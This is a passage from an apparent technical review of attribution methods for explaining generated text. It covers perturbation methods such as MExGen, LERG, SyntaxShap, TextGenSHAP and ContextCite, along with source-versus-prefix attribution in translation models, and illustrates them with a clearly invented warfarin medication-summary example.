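The German translation of "The patient stopped warfarin" is "Der Patient hat Warfarin abgesetzt". Replacing "stopped" with "takes" changes the translation to "Der Patient nimmt Warfarin", so both "hat" and "abgesetzt" disappear. Over many such changes, the method would group "stopped" with "hat" and "abgesetzt", although the two German words are not next to each other.

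Gurrapu and colleagues describe three tests of the method: on a system that converts spellings into pronunciations, on a dialogue system, and on English-to-German translations from three sources (Microsoft's Azure service, a neural network and a human translator). The human could be included because the method needs only inputs and outputs. The pronunciation test is the most informative, because spelling and sound correspond closely enough for people to check the links the method finds. For translation and dialogue, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported that the explanations were reasonable and often insightful, which is stronger evidence that they are plausible than that they are faithful.

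In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Ding, Liu and colleagues passed relevance scores backwards through the network from an output word to the source words and the words already translated. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (2018) was a visual tool for debugging translation models. A user could follow a sentence through the encoder, attention weights and beam search, then change something and see what the model would have written instead.

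Neither work is in Danilevsky and colleagues' reference list, probably because neither title contains a word like "explain" or "interpret". Their search will have missed papers on classifiers for the same reason, so the true share of papers on generation could be higher or lower than 8%.

Translation is also easier to explain than most kinds of generation, because most output words correspond to particular source words. Tuan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers "How are you today?" with "Good. Thank you for asking." The question prompted the answer, but no word in the answer translates a word in the question. Summaries are in between. In a patient summary, "warfarin" in the medicine list may be copied straight from the record, while "stable" may sum up three pages of notes.

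### Counts since 2023

The largest count covers roughly the decade to mid-2024. Calderon and Reichart retrieved 14,676 papers with keyword searches and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read the titles and abstracts. The model kept 2,009 as relevant and labeled each by research field, type of explanation and several other properties. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with 92% of the labels for type of explanation.

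The count does not separate papers on generation from papers on classification, because none of the labels covers the task. The closest substitute is a label for whether a paper uses a large language model. Gemini kept mislabeling older models as large ones, so Calderon and Reichart searched the abstracts for terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Llama". By this measure, the share of explanation papers in language processing that use large models rose from 2.5% in 2022 to 66.7% in 2024.

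That is a huge shift, but it doesn't show how much work there is on generation. The figures include a paper that has ChatGPT sort film reviews into positive and negative, but leave out one about an older translation network. Calderon and Reichart released their data, and their labeling prompt also requested a one-sentence summary of each paper's method, so someone could label the papers by task and count those on generation. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

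Newer reviews do not measure how much of the research is on generation. *Explainability in Practice* (2025) lists work on translation and text generation alongside work on classification, but the list is only a selection, so it does not show how common either is. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* covers 70 studies from 2017 to 2025. Only seven used transformers, the network design behind current language models, and transformers can also be used for classification. In medicine, at least, explanation research was still mostly about other kinds of model.

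Only examples therefore show the growth in methods for explaining generated text. SyntaxSHAP, MExGen and ContextCite all appeared in 2024, and by 2026 Trinh and colleagues were studying how tools like ContextCite handle facts that a model has already learned. There is more work now than the handful of papers before 2022, but these examples can't show whether research on generation has caught up.

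### Possible causes

The simplest explanation for the gap is that, until recently, few models generated text worth explaining. Gurrapu and colleagues write that summarizing a document in new words was still at an early stage until the early 2010s because it needed reliable text generation. When large language models became useful, explanation researchers turned to them within about two years, according to Calderon and Reichart's figures. This timing is good evidence for the explanation, but translation fits it less well. Microsoft was already selling machine translation in 2017, and still only a few researchers tried to explain it.

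Generated text is also harder to explain because the analyst must first decide which number to explain. Tuan and colleagues point out that treating every output token as a separate classification gives misleading comparisons. An input word may seem to affect one token most only because that token already had a high probability. They measured relative changes instead, and scored every pair of input and output segments. For a 2,000-token record and a 100-token summary, scoring every pair of tokens would produce 200,000 numbers, far more than a doctor could read.

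The difficulty is mathematical, and Calderon and Reichart likewise note that many methods were designed to explain a single decision. It is less certain how much this difficulty discouraged researchers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had a workable solution in 2017, but few researchers followed them.

The computation that generation requires is a weaker possible reason for the gap. If an analyst makes 1,000 altered copies of a patient's record, a classifier has to run 1,000 times, while a language model that writes a new 200-token summary for each copy has to take 200,000 steps. But the analyst can also keep the original summary and measure how probable it is given each copy. The model can score all the tokens of an existing text at once, so this takes only 1,000 runs, though each run is longer.

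Researchers also had approximations that needed less computation. Mosca and colleagues describe a 2018 version of Shapley values that saves time by considering only neighboring words. The computation required must have ruled out some experiments, especially on long documents, but the reviews contain no evidence that it led researchers to favor classifiers, so that explanation is conjecture for now.

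The lack of human explanations to compare with is a less important reason than it seems, even though only one of the 65 datasets is about translation. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that researchers use such datasets to train models and to check whether a model's highlights match people's, but a match shows only that an explanation is plausible. Researchers could have tested faithfulness on generated text without these datasets, because a deletion test needs no human highlights.

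Most research on classifiers didn't depend on these datasets either. Danilevsky and colleagues found that 32 of the 50 papers they surveyed evaluated explanations informally or not at all, and only 12 compared them with a correct answer. Datasets for generation are scarce, but that hasn't been shown to be why there is less research on it. It may even be that nobody built them because few people were working on explaining generation.

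Restricted access to models could also have held researchers back. Many of the best-known language models are available only through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send a prompt and receive text. Outsiders then cannot get the gradients that the integrated gradients method needs, and may not see the token probabilities either. Calderon and Reichart classify 84.6% of explanation papers in language processing as using methods specific to one model, which usually need access to its internals.

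This figure overstates the problem because it includes self-explanations, which a user can get by asking the model. The gap already existed when most researchers could run their own models, and one of the systems that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explained was a commercial service whose internals they couldn't see. Restricted access therefore can't have started the gap, though it may have slowed some work since 2022.

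Finally, researchers may have focused on other kinds of explanation. The table gives Calderon and Reichart's figures for the percentage of papers from 2023 and 2024 that used each type. It includes only four of their eleven types, so the columns do not add up to 100.

| Type of explanation | Language processing, no large model | Language processing, large model | Other fields, no large model | Other fields, large model |
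|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, except LIME and SHAP | 37.4 | 19.4 | 41.9 | 24.3 |
| LIME and SHAP | 6.3 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 4.3 |
| Self-explanations | 10.9 | 30.8 | 6.2 | 48.7 |
| Network internals | 10.6 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Attribution is only about half as common in papers on large models as in other papers, while self-explanations are several times more common. Research on network internals is also more common, but only within language processing. *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical systems that carry out tasks in several steps, likewise describes several recent systems that explain themselves by displaying their own reasoning steps or arguments.

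A smaller share doesn't have to mean fewer papers, because Calderon and Reichart also found that the number of explanation papers doubled after large language models arrived. They suggest that people outside language processing favor self-explanations because simple prompting can produce them, and that self-explanations help with outputs that consist of many decisions. Researchers may therefore have turned to self-explanations partly because the other obstacles made attribution hard to apply to generated text, in which case the shift did not create the original gap.

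The size of the gap also depends on whether these papers count as explainability research. Danilevsky and colleagues looked for explanations of how a model arrives at a particular result, and discarded 57 of the 107 papers they found. Calderon and Reichart accept any approach that gives insight into how a language system works, including sets of test sentences that reveal what a model gets wrong. Under the narrower definition, research on generation clearly lagged until 2022 and may still lag. Under the broader one, generation may no longer be neglected, since two-thirds of the language-processing papers in 2024 used large language models.

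But the broad definition includes self-explanations whether or not they are faithful. Calderon and Reichart themselves are concerned by the rapid adoption of self-explanations, because researchers still disagree about how reliable these explanations are.

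## Experiments that change the input and watch the output

Perturbation methods change a model's input and measure how the output changes, so they do not rely on what the model writes about itself. If the model is a classifier, the analyst can measure the change in one probability. To measure a change in generated text, the analyst first needs a scalarizer, a function that turns the text into one number, and the choice of scalarizer affects which parts of the input appear to matter.

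### Turning a text into a number

If the model's probabilities are available, the usual scalarizer is the mean log-probability of the original output. The analyst keeps the original output y fixed, gives the model an altered input x, and looks up how probable each of the output's ℓ tokens has become:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, and dividing by ℓ corrects for length. The simplest attribution method leaves out one sentence at a time and scores each sentence as S for the full input minus S for the input without it.

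Suppose the patient's record has only three sentences, and the model writes "Takes warfarin 5 mg daily." The table gives invented probabilities for the four tokens in the model's sentence (counting "5 mg" as one).

| Record given to the model | "Takes" | "warfarin" | "5 mg" | "daily" | Mean log-probability | Score of the missing sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.236 | |
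| Without "Has atrial fibrillation." | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.258 | 0.02 |
| Without "Takes warfarin 5 mg daily." | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −1.335 | 1.10 |
| Without "Warfarin stopped, apixaban started." | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.108 | −0.13 |

The admission note gets by far the highest score, and the diagnosis has little effect. The note about the switch gets a negative score because removing it makes the false line more probable. That note did influence the model, but too weakly to prevent the error. It is the sentence a doctor most needs to see, but a display that highlights only positive scores would leave it unmarked.

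Averaging can also hide an important change in a long output. If removing a note cuts the probability of "warfarin" from 0.60 to 0.05 in a 200-token summary and doesn't change the probabilities of the other tokens, the mean log-probability (natural log) falls by only 0.012. An analyst who doubts one line should therefore score that line by itself.

Many commercial models return only text, so the analyst has the model write a new output for each altered input and measures how similar it is to the original output. Monteiro Paes and colleagues built five such measures into MExGen. One compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. Another, BERTScore, matches the two texts token by token. Two use a second, smaller model to calculate how probable the original output would be as a summary of the new one. The last estimates whether one text follows logically from the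 other.

Similarity scores can miss the change in output that matters most. Suppose a record mentions a stomach bleed and the model writes "The patient should not take warfarin." If the sentence about the bleed is removed, the model writes "The patient should take warfarin." If an unrelated sentence about diet is removed instead, it writes "Warfarin is contraindicated", which means much the same as the original. The F1 score, a simple measure of shared words, is 0.91 for the dangerous version and 0.22 for the harmless one. When a sentence's importance is calculated as one minus this similarity, the sentence about the bleed scores only 0.09, while the one about diet scores 0.78.

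The measures in MExGen are less crude than counting words, but they may still rate a sentence and its negation as similar because both are about the same thing. The test of logical entailment should do better, since "should take" does not follow from "should not take". The test has to run in both directions, as it did in the MExGen experiments, because a summary that merely omits a warning still follows from the original.

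An analyst with a specific worry can use a yes-or-no rule instead. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets the user write a rule, such as one that checks whether the answer contains "no", then requests ten responses for each altered input and counts how many satisfy the rule. A rule that checks whether the summary recommends warfarin would catch the dropped "not". However, ten responses give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points.

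The choice of scalarizer makes a large difference. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained the same news summaries with each scalarizer and compared the resulting rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The text-only scalarizers agreed fairly well with one another (0.68 to 0.95) but much less with log-probability (0.43 to 0.58). On a question-answering task, the correlation between the text-only scalarizers and log-probability was below 0.4. Someone who can see only a model's text may therefore get a quite different explanation of the same output than someone who can see its probabilities.

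The researchers removed the highest-ranked words and measured how much the output changed, using three different scalarizers. Rankings based on log-probability did well on all three, so the researchers recommend log-probability whenever it is available. It often isn't, because some services report only the few most probable tokens at each step, and an altered input can make the original tokens too improbable to appear on that list.

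### Replies that share no words with the prompt

Before choosing a scalarizer, the analyst has to decide which text to explain. In their work on dialogue, Tuan and colleagues chose the reply a person had given in the same conversation. They reasoned that a sampled reply is only one of many the model could have produced, and that errors accumulate during generation. Their method, LERG, therefore measures which words of the prompt make the human reply more probable. Used this way, it shows what the model has learned about conversation but cannot explain a false statement the model wrote itself, although the same formula would work on the model's own output.

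LERG has a version based on LIME and another based on Shapley values. The second averages, over many random subsets of the prompt, how much adding word i raises the log-probability of output token j:

φᵢⱼ = average of [ log p(yⱼ | subset with i, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) − log p(yⱼ | subset without i, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) ]

The logarithms make the changes relative, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 counts as much as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01.

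Tuan and colleagues tested LERG on two models they had trained further on everyday conversations. They removed the highest-ranked words and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the reply becomes less probable. The Shapley version did 12.8% better than a comparable method without LERG's changes, and the LIME version did 2.2% better than LIME. When they kept only the highest-ranked words, the gains were 5.1% and 3.4%.

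In the second test, the words LERG chose sometimes made the human reply more probable than the full prompt did. Tuan and colleagues took this as a success because the method had left out words that made the model less certain. But an explanation should account for what the model does with the full prompt, including the words that make the reply less probable. A method that omits those words can do well on the test and still give a one-sided explanation.

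They also showed people the 20% of words that each method ranked highest in each of 200 conversations and asked them to pick the right reply from four. People were right 56% of the time with words from the Shapley version of LERG and 46% with words from LIME. Guessing would give 25%, but people shown random words scored 36%, so more than a third of the Shapley version's gain over guessing came from seeing any words at all. Because the right answer was a human reply, the experiment shows that the words point to a sensible reply, but not that they drove the model's output.

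### Fewer combinations of words

The number of word combinations needed to compute a Shapley value doubles with each extra word. SyntaxShap uses grammar to reduce this number. A parser arranges the sentence as a tree, usually with the main verb at the top. In "The doctor stopped the drug", "stopped" is at the top, "doctor" and "drug" are on the second level, and the two articles are on the third. SyntaxShap allows a combination only if it contains every word above some level, any selection of words from that level, and no words below it. This leaves 8 combinations instead of 32. For a 15-word sentence with three words on each of five levels, it leaves 36 instead of 32,768.

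Unlike ordinary Shapley values, these scores do not add up to the total effect. A weighted variant also divides each word's score by the word's level in the tree, assuming that words near the top matter more.

Amara and colleagues tested SyntaxShap on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They kept only the half of each sentence that a method ranked highest and measured how far the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens dropped, where a smaller drop is better.

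| Method | Mistral 7B: negation | Mistral 7B: general facts | Mistral 7B: stories | GPT-2: negation | GPT-2: general facts | GPT-2: stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap, weighted | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

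On Mistral, SyntaxShap beat the other methods, but its unweighted version improved on a random ranking by only 7% to 13%. On GPT-2, removing one word at a time did better than SyntaxShap on all three datasets. That method did worse than a random ranking on Mistral, which is hard to explain if it measures anything about the model. The problem may be how the test handled removed words on Mistral, not the rankings themselves. If so, SyntaxShap's lead there is weaker evidence for the method than it seems.

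These are early results on an easy version of the problem. The method explained only the next token, and the sentences used were 5 to 15 tokens long and stated general facts or told everyday stories. None came from a safety-critical field, although the paper opens with safety-critical uses.

In a smaller experiment, Amara and colleagues examined 22 sentences in which Mistral ignored a negation, for example by completing "A father is not a" with "father". They expected the explanations to rate "not" as unimportant, since the model had apparently disregarded it, but SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of cases. They concluded that the model's reasoning differs from what people expect.

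The experiment can't distinguish whether the model used "not" in some unexpected way or SyntaxShap overstated the word's importance. Either may be true. The weighted variant gives extra weight to words near the top of the tree, and parsers usually place "not" there, attached directly to the verb. One way to find out would be to replace "not" in each sentence and see whether the prediction changes.

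### Long documents

A patient's record can run to thousands of words, far too many for an analyst to remove one by one. MExGen works from coarse to fine:

1. It splits the document into sentences (or paragraphs) and scores each one.
2. It selects the few sentences with the highest scores.
3. It splits those into phrases or words and leaves the others whole.
4. It scores the resulting mixture of sentences and smaller pieces.

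Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried three ways of calculating the scores. Leave-one-out removes each piece in turn. C-LIME fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but removes at most two or three pieces at once. It uses roughly five to ten altered copies for each piece, whereas LIME would use thousands in total. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by removing a piece only together with its near neighbors. In all three, the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of pieces.

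This saving depends on selecting the right sentences. In the warfarin example, the note about the switch has the lowest score of the three, so MExGen would split up the admission note and leave the switch note whole. The analyst would not learn how the word "stopped" affected the output.

To compare methods, the researchers extended the deletion test by removing the highest-ranked pieces one at a time until a fifth of the tokens were gone. They plotted how far the output's score fell and calculated the area under the curve. A larger area means the method found influential pieces sooner. They mainly compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a method from the SHAP software library that divides a text into spans and scores each span separately for every output token. The researchers summed these scores to get one per span, and ran the model about as many times for PartitionSHAP as for the most demanding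 MExGen variant.

XSum and CNN/Daily Mail are collections of news articles to summarize, and SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Figures can be compared only within a row, because the scalarizer differs from model to model.

| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSum, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
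| XSum, Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

MExGen did better on seven of the eight pairs, but on CNN/Daily Mail with Flan-UL2, PartitionSHAP beat all three MExGen variants. In an earlier version of the paper, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used only 100 articles from each news collection, and leave-one-out scored lower than PartitionSHAP on both Flan-UL2 pairs (18.4 to 20.0 on XSum and 28.3 to 30.7 on CNN/Daily Mail). With 500 articles and different settings, the XSum result reversed, so a difference of a point or two may not mean much.

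On most pairs, leave-one-out provides most of the gain over PartitionSHAP. This suggests that the gain comes mainly from splitting the text at grammatical boundaries and refining the best sentences, and less from the more elaborate calculations. For the larger models, all three variants used leave-one-out on whole sentences and differed only in later steps.

The researchers also compared C-LIME with the version of LIME in the Captum software library. They gave both the same pieces of text and the same number of runs, and C-LIME did clearly better. This comparison isolates the effect of removing only a few pieces at a time, but it covers just one model and dataset, DistilBART on XSum, because Captum's version needs output probabilities and does not support every model.

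Llama-3-8B dates from 2024. The largest model in the MExGen experiments was DeepSeek-V3, on which the three variants again came within 0.6 points of one another. The researchers did not test PartitionSHAP on DeepSeek-V3, so it is still unclear whether MExGen keeps its lead on larger models. The outputs were also short, limited to 100 tokens for models accessed through an API.

### Highlights that people preferred

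Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each saw DistilBART's summaries of news articles, with the influential parts of each article highlighted, and compared pairs of highlights from different methods. When asked which highlights better explained how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose those based on BERTScore and 35% chose those based on log-probability. Overall, 64% preferred the BERTScore highlights and 31% preferred the log-probability ones.

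In the automated tests, by contrast, log-probability was the most dependable scalarizer. The researchers infer that in some cases users may lose nothing by having access only to the text. But the participants couldn't see what had influenced the model, so they could judge only whether the highlights looked right. BERTScore compares the meanings of texts, so it may highlight passages that resemble the summary, as a person would. The survey suggests that BERTScore's highlights are plausible but does not show that they are faithful.

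The participants' other judgments also differed from the automated scores. According to the earlier version by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, participants rated L-SHAP lowest for fidelity, although it had done as well as C-LIME in the deletion tests. Their ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly, although PartitionSHAP had scored about a third lower on the same model and dataset. Participants slightly preferred highlighting phrases to highlighting whole sentences (56% to 44%), but this could have been due to chance.

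Boyle and colleagues found a clearer preference between MExGen and PartitionSHAP, but in a much smaller study. Four experts each compared ten sets of three explanations, one from MExGen, one from PartitionSHAP and one based on text that a person had divided by hand. They chose the hand-divided explanation as the most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. Dividing by hand helped most with questions that required combining several facts. People could isolate a phrase such as "signature and only dish", while the automatic methods sometimes produced fragments that made little sense. An engineer investigating one error could divide the text by hand, but a hospital can't expect doctors to do this for every record.

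### The number of runs

The main obstacle for Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, was computing time. They estimated Shapley values for individual words in prompts containing ten documents, using 100 random orders of the words. On one data-center graphics processor, a single explanation took 12.3 hours for the model T5-large and 20.3 hours for the larger T5-XXL.

TextGenSHAP reduces this in two main ways. It first scores whole documents and then looks inside only those that pass a threshold, as MExGen does with sentences. It also stores the model's earlier answers in a tree, because altered prompts often lead to the same few answers, and checks in one pass whether the model would produce one of them again. The model writes a new answer token by token only if the check fails. This technique, called speculative decoding, gives exactly the same answers as running the model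 normally.

At its fastest setting, which also skips the most text, TextGenSHAP took 10 minutes to produce an explanation for T5-large and 66 minutes for T5-XXL. It could score whole documents in under 9 seconds with a model that encodes each document separately, because the model had to process each one only once.

TextGenSHAP also doesn't require a list of possible answers in advance. It treats each word as a voter and credits it for raising the probability of any answer that appears. It ignores reductions in probability, so the note about the switch would get no negative score for "warfarin". The note could still get credit for "apixaban" if some altered record produced that answer.

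Enouen and colleagues tested the scores by using them to re-rank documents in a search for passages containing the answer. On one dataset, a summary measure of how many relevant documents ranked near the top rose from 84.2 to 88.5. But ranking by the model's attention weights, which take much less computation to get, gave 88.4. On a second dataset the measure fell from 80.2 to 77.3, which the researchers attribute to missing relevance labels. Better ranking would show that the scores are useful for search, but it is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

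ContextCite (2024) removes random sets of sentences from the context, measures how probable the original response remains each time, and fits a linear model that gives most sentences a weight of exactly zero. If only a few sentences matter, a few dozen runs can be enough to find them. However, the method needs the language model's probabilities and works at one level of detail, usually the sentence.

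Removing many sentences at once also helps detect duplicates, which leave-one-out misses. Suppose either of two notes in a 100-sentence record is enough to make the model write "warfarin". If the analyst removes each sentence with a probability of one half, both notes are missing in about a quarter of the runs, and an ordinary linear fit gives each note half of the effect. If C-LIME removes two sentences at a time, it removes both notes once in 4,950 tries on average, so it would rarely detect their effect. L-SHAP never removes both unless they are close together. The restrictions that limit the computation and keep the altered text close to the original also mean that these methods rarely detect repeated information, which is common in patients' records.

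The newest approach, from August 2026, does nearly all the work in advance, so once training is done, an explanation requires no further runs of the original model. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) collect prompts and responses from a model. By contrasting real pairs with mismatched ones, they train a small network to give a low score, called energy, to sentences that belong together. A second small network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the response. The researchers explained outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-Mini, which is available only through an API. The two small networks together have about 181 million weights, compared with 8 billion for Llama-3.1-8B.

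In one check, the researchers gave the first network 500 response sentences, each with the prompt sentence it depended on and a decoy about the same topic. The network picked the correct prompt sentence over the decoy 95% of the time. A version that had learned only to recognize the model's style did so 57% of the time, little better than guessing.

Rezaee and colleagues call their attributions observational rather than causal. The method learns which sentences tend to go together, so it would probably link the warfarin line to the admission note even if the model would have written "warfarin" without the note. This makes the attribution similar to a source link. An optional training step reduces the problem by running the model on prompts with sentences removed, but this adds model runs to the training.

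Another comparison points to the same weakness. For short biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from lists of facts, the method agreed more with a simple word-matching rule, which ignores the model, than with leave-one-out, which measures what the model does when a fact is missing. The method's first choice was among the word-matching rule's top two 71% of the time and among leave-one-out's top two 58% of the time.

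The table shows how many model runs these methods would need for one output based on a record of 40 sentences and 160 phrases, excluding the run that produced the output.

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values for sentences | about 1.1 trillion |
| SHAP library's default sampling, ten responses each | up to 21,280 |
| SHAP library's default sampling, one response each | up to 2,128 |
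| MExGen with C-LIME, at its settings for large models | about 200 |
| Leave-one-out for sentences | 40 |
| ContextCite | a few dozen |
| Energy-based method | none after training |

CafGa requests ten responses for each sample, but when a user is waiting, it takes fewer samples than the SHAP library's default. Each run also takes more computation when only the model's text is available, because the model has to write a new output each time. Even at 200 runs each, explaining all of a hospital's 100,000 medicine lists a year would take 20 million runs. A hospital would more likely use these methods on the few lists that someone has questioned.

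### Text that nobody would write

All perturbation methods except the energy-based one measure what the model does with altered text, which may be unlike anything a person would write. Removing a whole sentence from a record usually leaves it readable, but removing individual words often makes it unreadable or changes its meaning. Without "stopped", the note "Warfarin stopped, apixaban started" becomes "Warfarin, apixaban started", which reads as if the patient began taking both. The probability of "warfarin" would then rise because the note is now false, not simply because information is missing.

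Some researchers replace words instead of deleting them. ReAGent, a 2024 method for generative models, uses a second language model to suggest replacements that fit the context, then measures how the probability of the next token changes. In a test of attribution methods, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) likewise rewrite the important words to produce fluent sentences that could have appeared in the model's training data. They argue that deletion is especially unsuitable for models trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text.

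Using a second model to replace removed words keeps the text fluent but creates other problems. The second model may put "warfarin" back where the analyst removed it, which would make the word seem unimportant. If it replaces "stopped" with "started", the score measures the difference between those two words, and "paused" would give a different score. The analyst therefore has to report the replacement word along with the score.

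The available evidence doesn't show that replacing removed words works better in practice than leaving gaps. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling the gaps with words suggested by a language model and found no measurable benefit over leaving them empty. Amara and colleagues compared hiding words from the model's attention with replacing them by random words. With random words, the scores hardly changed for Mistral and were slightly worse for GPT-2, and the methods ranked in the same order. But a sentence full of random words is no more natural than one full of gaps, so this result can't show how the methods would rank on ordinary text.

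Testing these methods by deletion is also somewhat circular. MExGen calculates its scores by removing pieces of text, and the test checks them the same way. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that an explanation generally did best when the test used the same scalarizer as the explanation. A good result is still informative, because the test removes many pieces together while leave-one-out removes them one at a time, and the two could have disagreed. It shows that the ranking predicts the effects of further deletions, but not whether it predicts the effects of ordinary edits.

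Deletion can answer some practical questions. Notes do go missing from patients' records, so engineers can use it to learn what the model writes without the admission note, regardless of what that shows about the original summary. For other questions, an engineer can make changes that could occur in a real record. To test whether the word "stopped" affects the warfarin line, the engineer could replace the note with "Warfarin continued, apixaban not started" and compare the line's probability in the two versions. If the probability is about the same, the information that makes the line false has little effect on whether the model writes it.

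## Experiments that trace influence through the words already generated

Suppose a model starts its summary with "Blood thinner on admission: warfarin" and ten lines later writes "Takes warfarin 5 mg daily." An engineer who doubts the second line deletes the admission note from the prompt and checks how probable that line is now. The probability may hardly fall, because the model's first line still contains the drug's name. The note led to the error, but it gets a low score because its influence passed through text the model had already generated.

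### Source text and generated prefix

Researchers who studied machine translation were the first to separate the two kinds of influence. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which Ding and colleagues had used in 2017 to pass scores backwards through a translation network. At each layer, the method divides the score of the model's top choice for the next token among the units that contributed to it. The total stays constant, so at each step t the shares of the source text and the generated prefix add up to 1:

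Rₜ(source) + Rₜ(prefix) = 1

The source has a share of 1 for the first word because there is no prefix yet. On 1,000 English-French sentence pairs, the source's share fell as the translation grew, and it dropped sharply for the marker that ends the sentence. Models trained on more data relied more on the source.

Voita and colleagues then made the model continue from the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. Even a one-token beginning made the source's share fall sharply at every later position. They took this as a sign that the model tends to hallucinate, which in translation means writing fluent text that does not match the source.

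They traced part of the problem to training. A translation model normally learns by continuing correct translations, so it isn't trained to continue its own mistakes, a mismatch called exposure bias. Training that scores the model's own complete translations avoids this bias, and it gave the source its largest share of influence after an incorrect opening. Replacing 10% of the prefix tokens with random ones during training also raised the source's share.

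But a low source share after an artificial false start is only indirect evidence about hallucinations. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) examined English-to-Chinese translations that became hallucinations when the source text changed slightly. The source's share was about 0.1 higher in these hallucinations than in the original translations. The paper suggests that hallucinations a model produces by itself may differ from those researchers provoke with a random prefix.

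A low share for the source may be a warning, but a high share shows only that the model used the source, possibly wrongly. The false warfarin line would probably have a high share, since the drug and the dose both come from the patient's record.

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduces ALTI+, a method that scores every source token and every prefix token for a single prediction. In each layer, it measures how much each token's representation contributes to the next layer's, sets negative contributions to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then multiplies the contributions along each path through the layers and adds up the products.

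Earlier researchers had noticed that hallucinating models direct most of their attention to the final punctuation mark and the end marker, which carry little information about the source. Ferrando and colleagues used ALTI+ to reinterpret this warning sign. They found that attention to these tokens lets information from the prefix through, so a model that shows this pattern is relying on what it has already written. They too associate hallucination with a lack of source contribution, which again conflicts with the English–Chinese result.

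### Why this word and not another

A score for "warfarin" mixes several questions together. Some parts of the record make the model write a drug name at all, while others make it choose warfarin over a different drug. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separated these by asking why the model chose one token, a, instead of a named alternative, b. If the analyst removes part i of the input x, the contrastive score is

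Cᵢ = [log p(a | x) − log p(a | x without i)] − [log p(b | x) − log p(b | x without i)]

The first bracket is the ordinary leave-one-out score for a, and the second is the same score for b. An analyst with access to gradients can instead take the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' scores.

The three-sentence patient record from the perturbation experiments shows what the contrast adds. The table repeats the invented probabilities for "warfarin" and adds others for "apixaban".

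| Sentence removed | p("warfarin") | p("apixaban") | Ordinary score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | | |
| "Has atrial fibrillation." | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| "Takes warfarin 5 mg daily." | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.48 | 3.58 |
| "Warfarin stopped, apixaban started." | 0.95 | 0.01 | −0.46 | −3.86 |

The note about the switch looks unimportant by the ordinary score, but it has the strongest influence of the three by the contrastive score, because the model would have given apixaban almost no probability without it. The note made the right answer more likely, but the model still followed the admission note.

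Yin and Neubig also tested their explanations on people, who had to predict which of two tokens a model would choose. Contrastive explanations helped the participants more than ordinary ones did. The test suits the method, since the participants faced the same choice between two tokens that the explanations addressed.

However, someone has to name the alternative. A doctor who already suspects apixaban has probably found the note. An engineer could use the model's second most probable token instead, but that might be the same drug with a capital letter, "Warfarin".

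Inseq, a toolkit that Sarti and colleagues released in 2023, lets researchers apply many attribution methods to generated text without writing code for each one. At each generation step, it can show scores for the source text and the words already generated. Nguyen counts it among the tools that mostly explain local predictions, such as the probability of the next token, often without specifying what question the scores are meant to answer.

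When Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a model's short answers to 120 questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude from such scores that the question hardly mattered, since the question may have shaped those earlier tokens. To find out whether it did, an analyst has to trace the tokens' influence back to the prompt.

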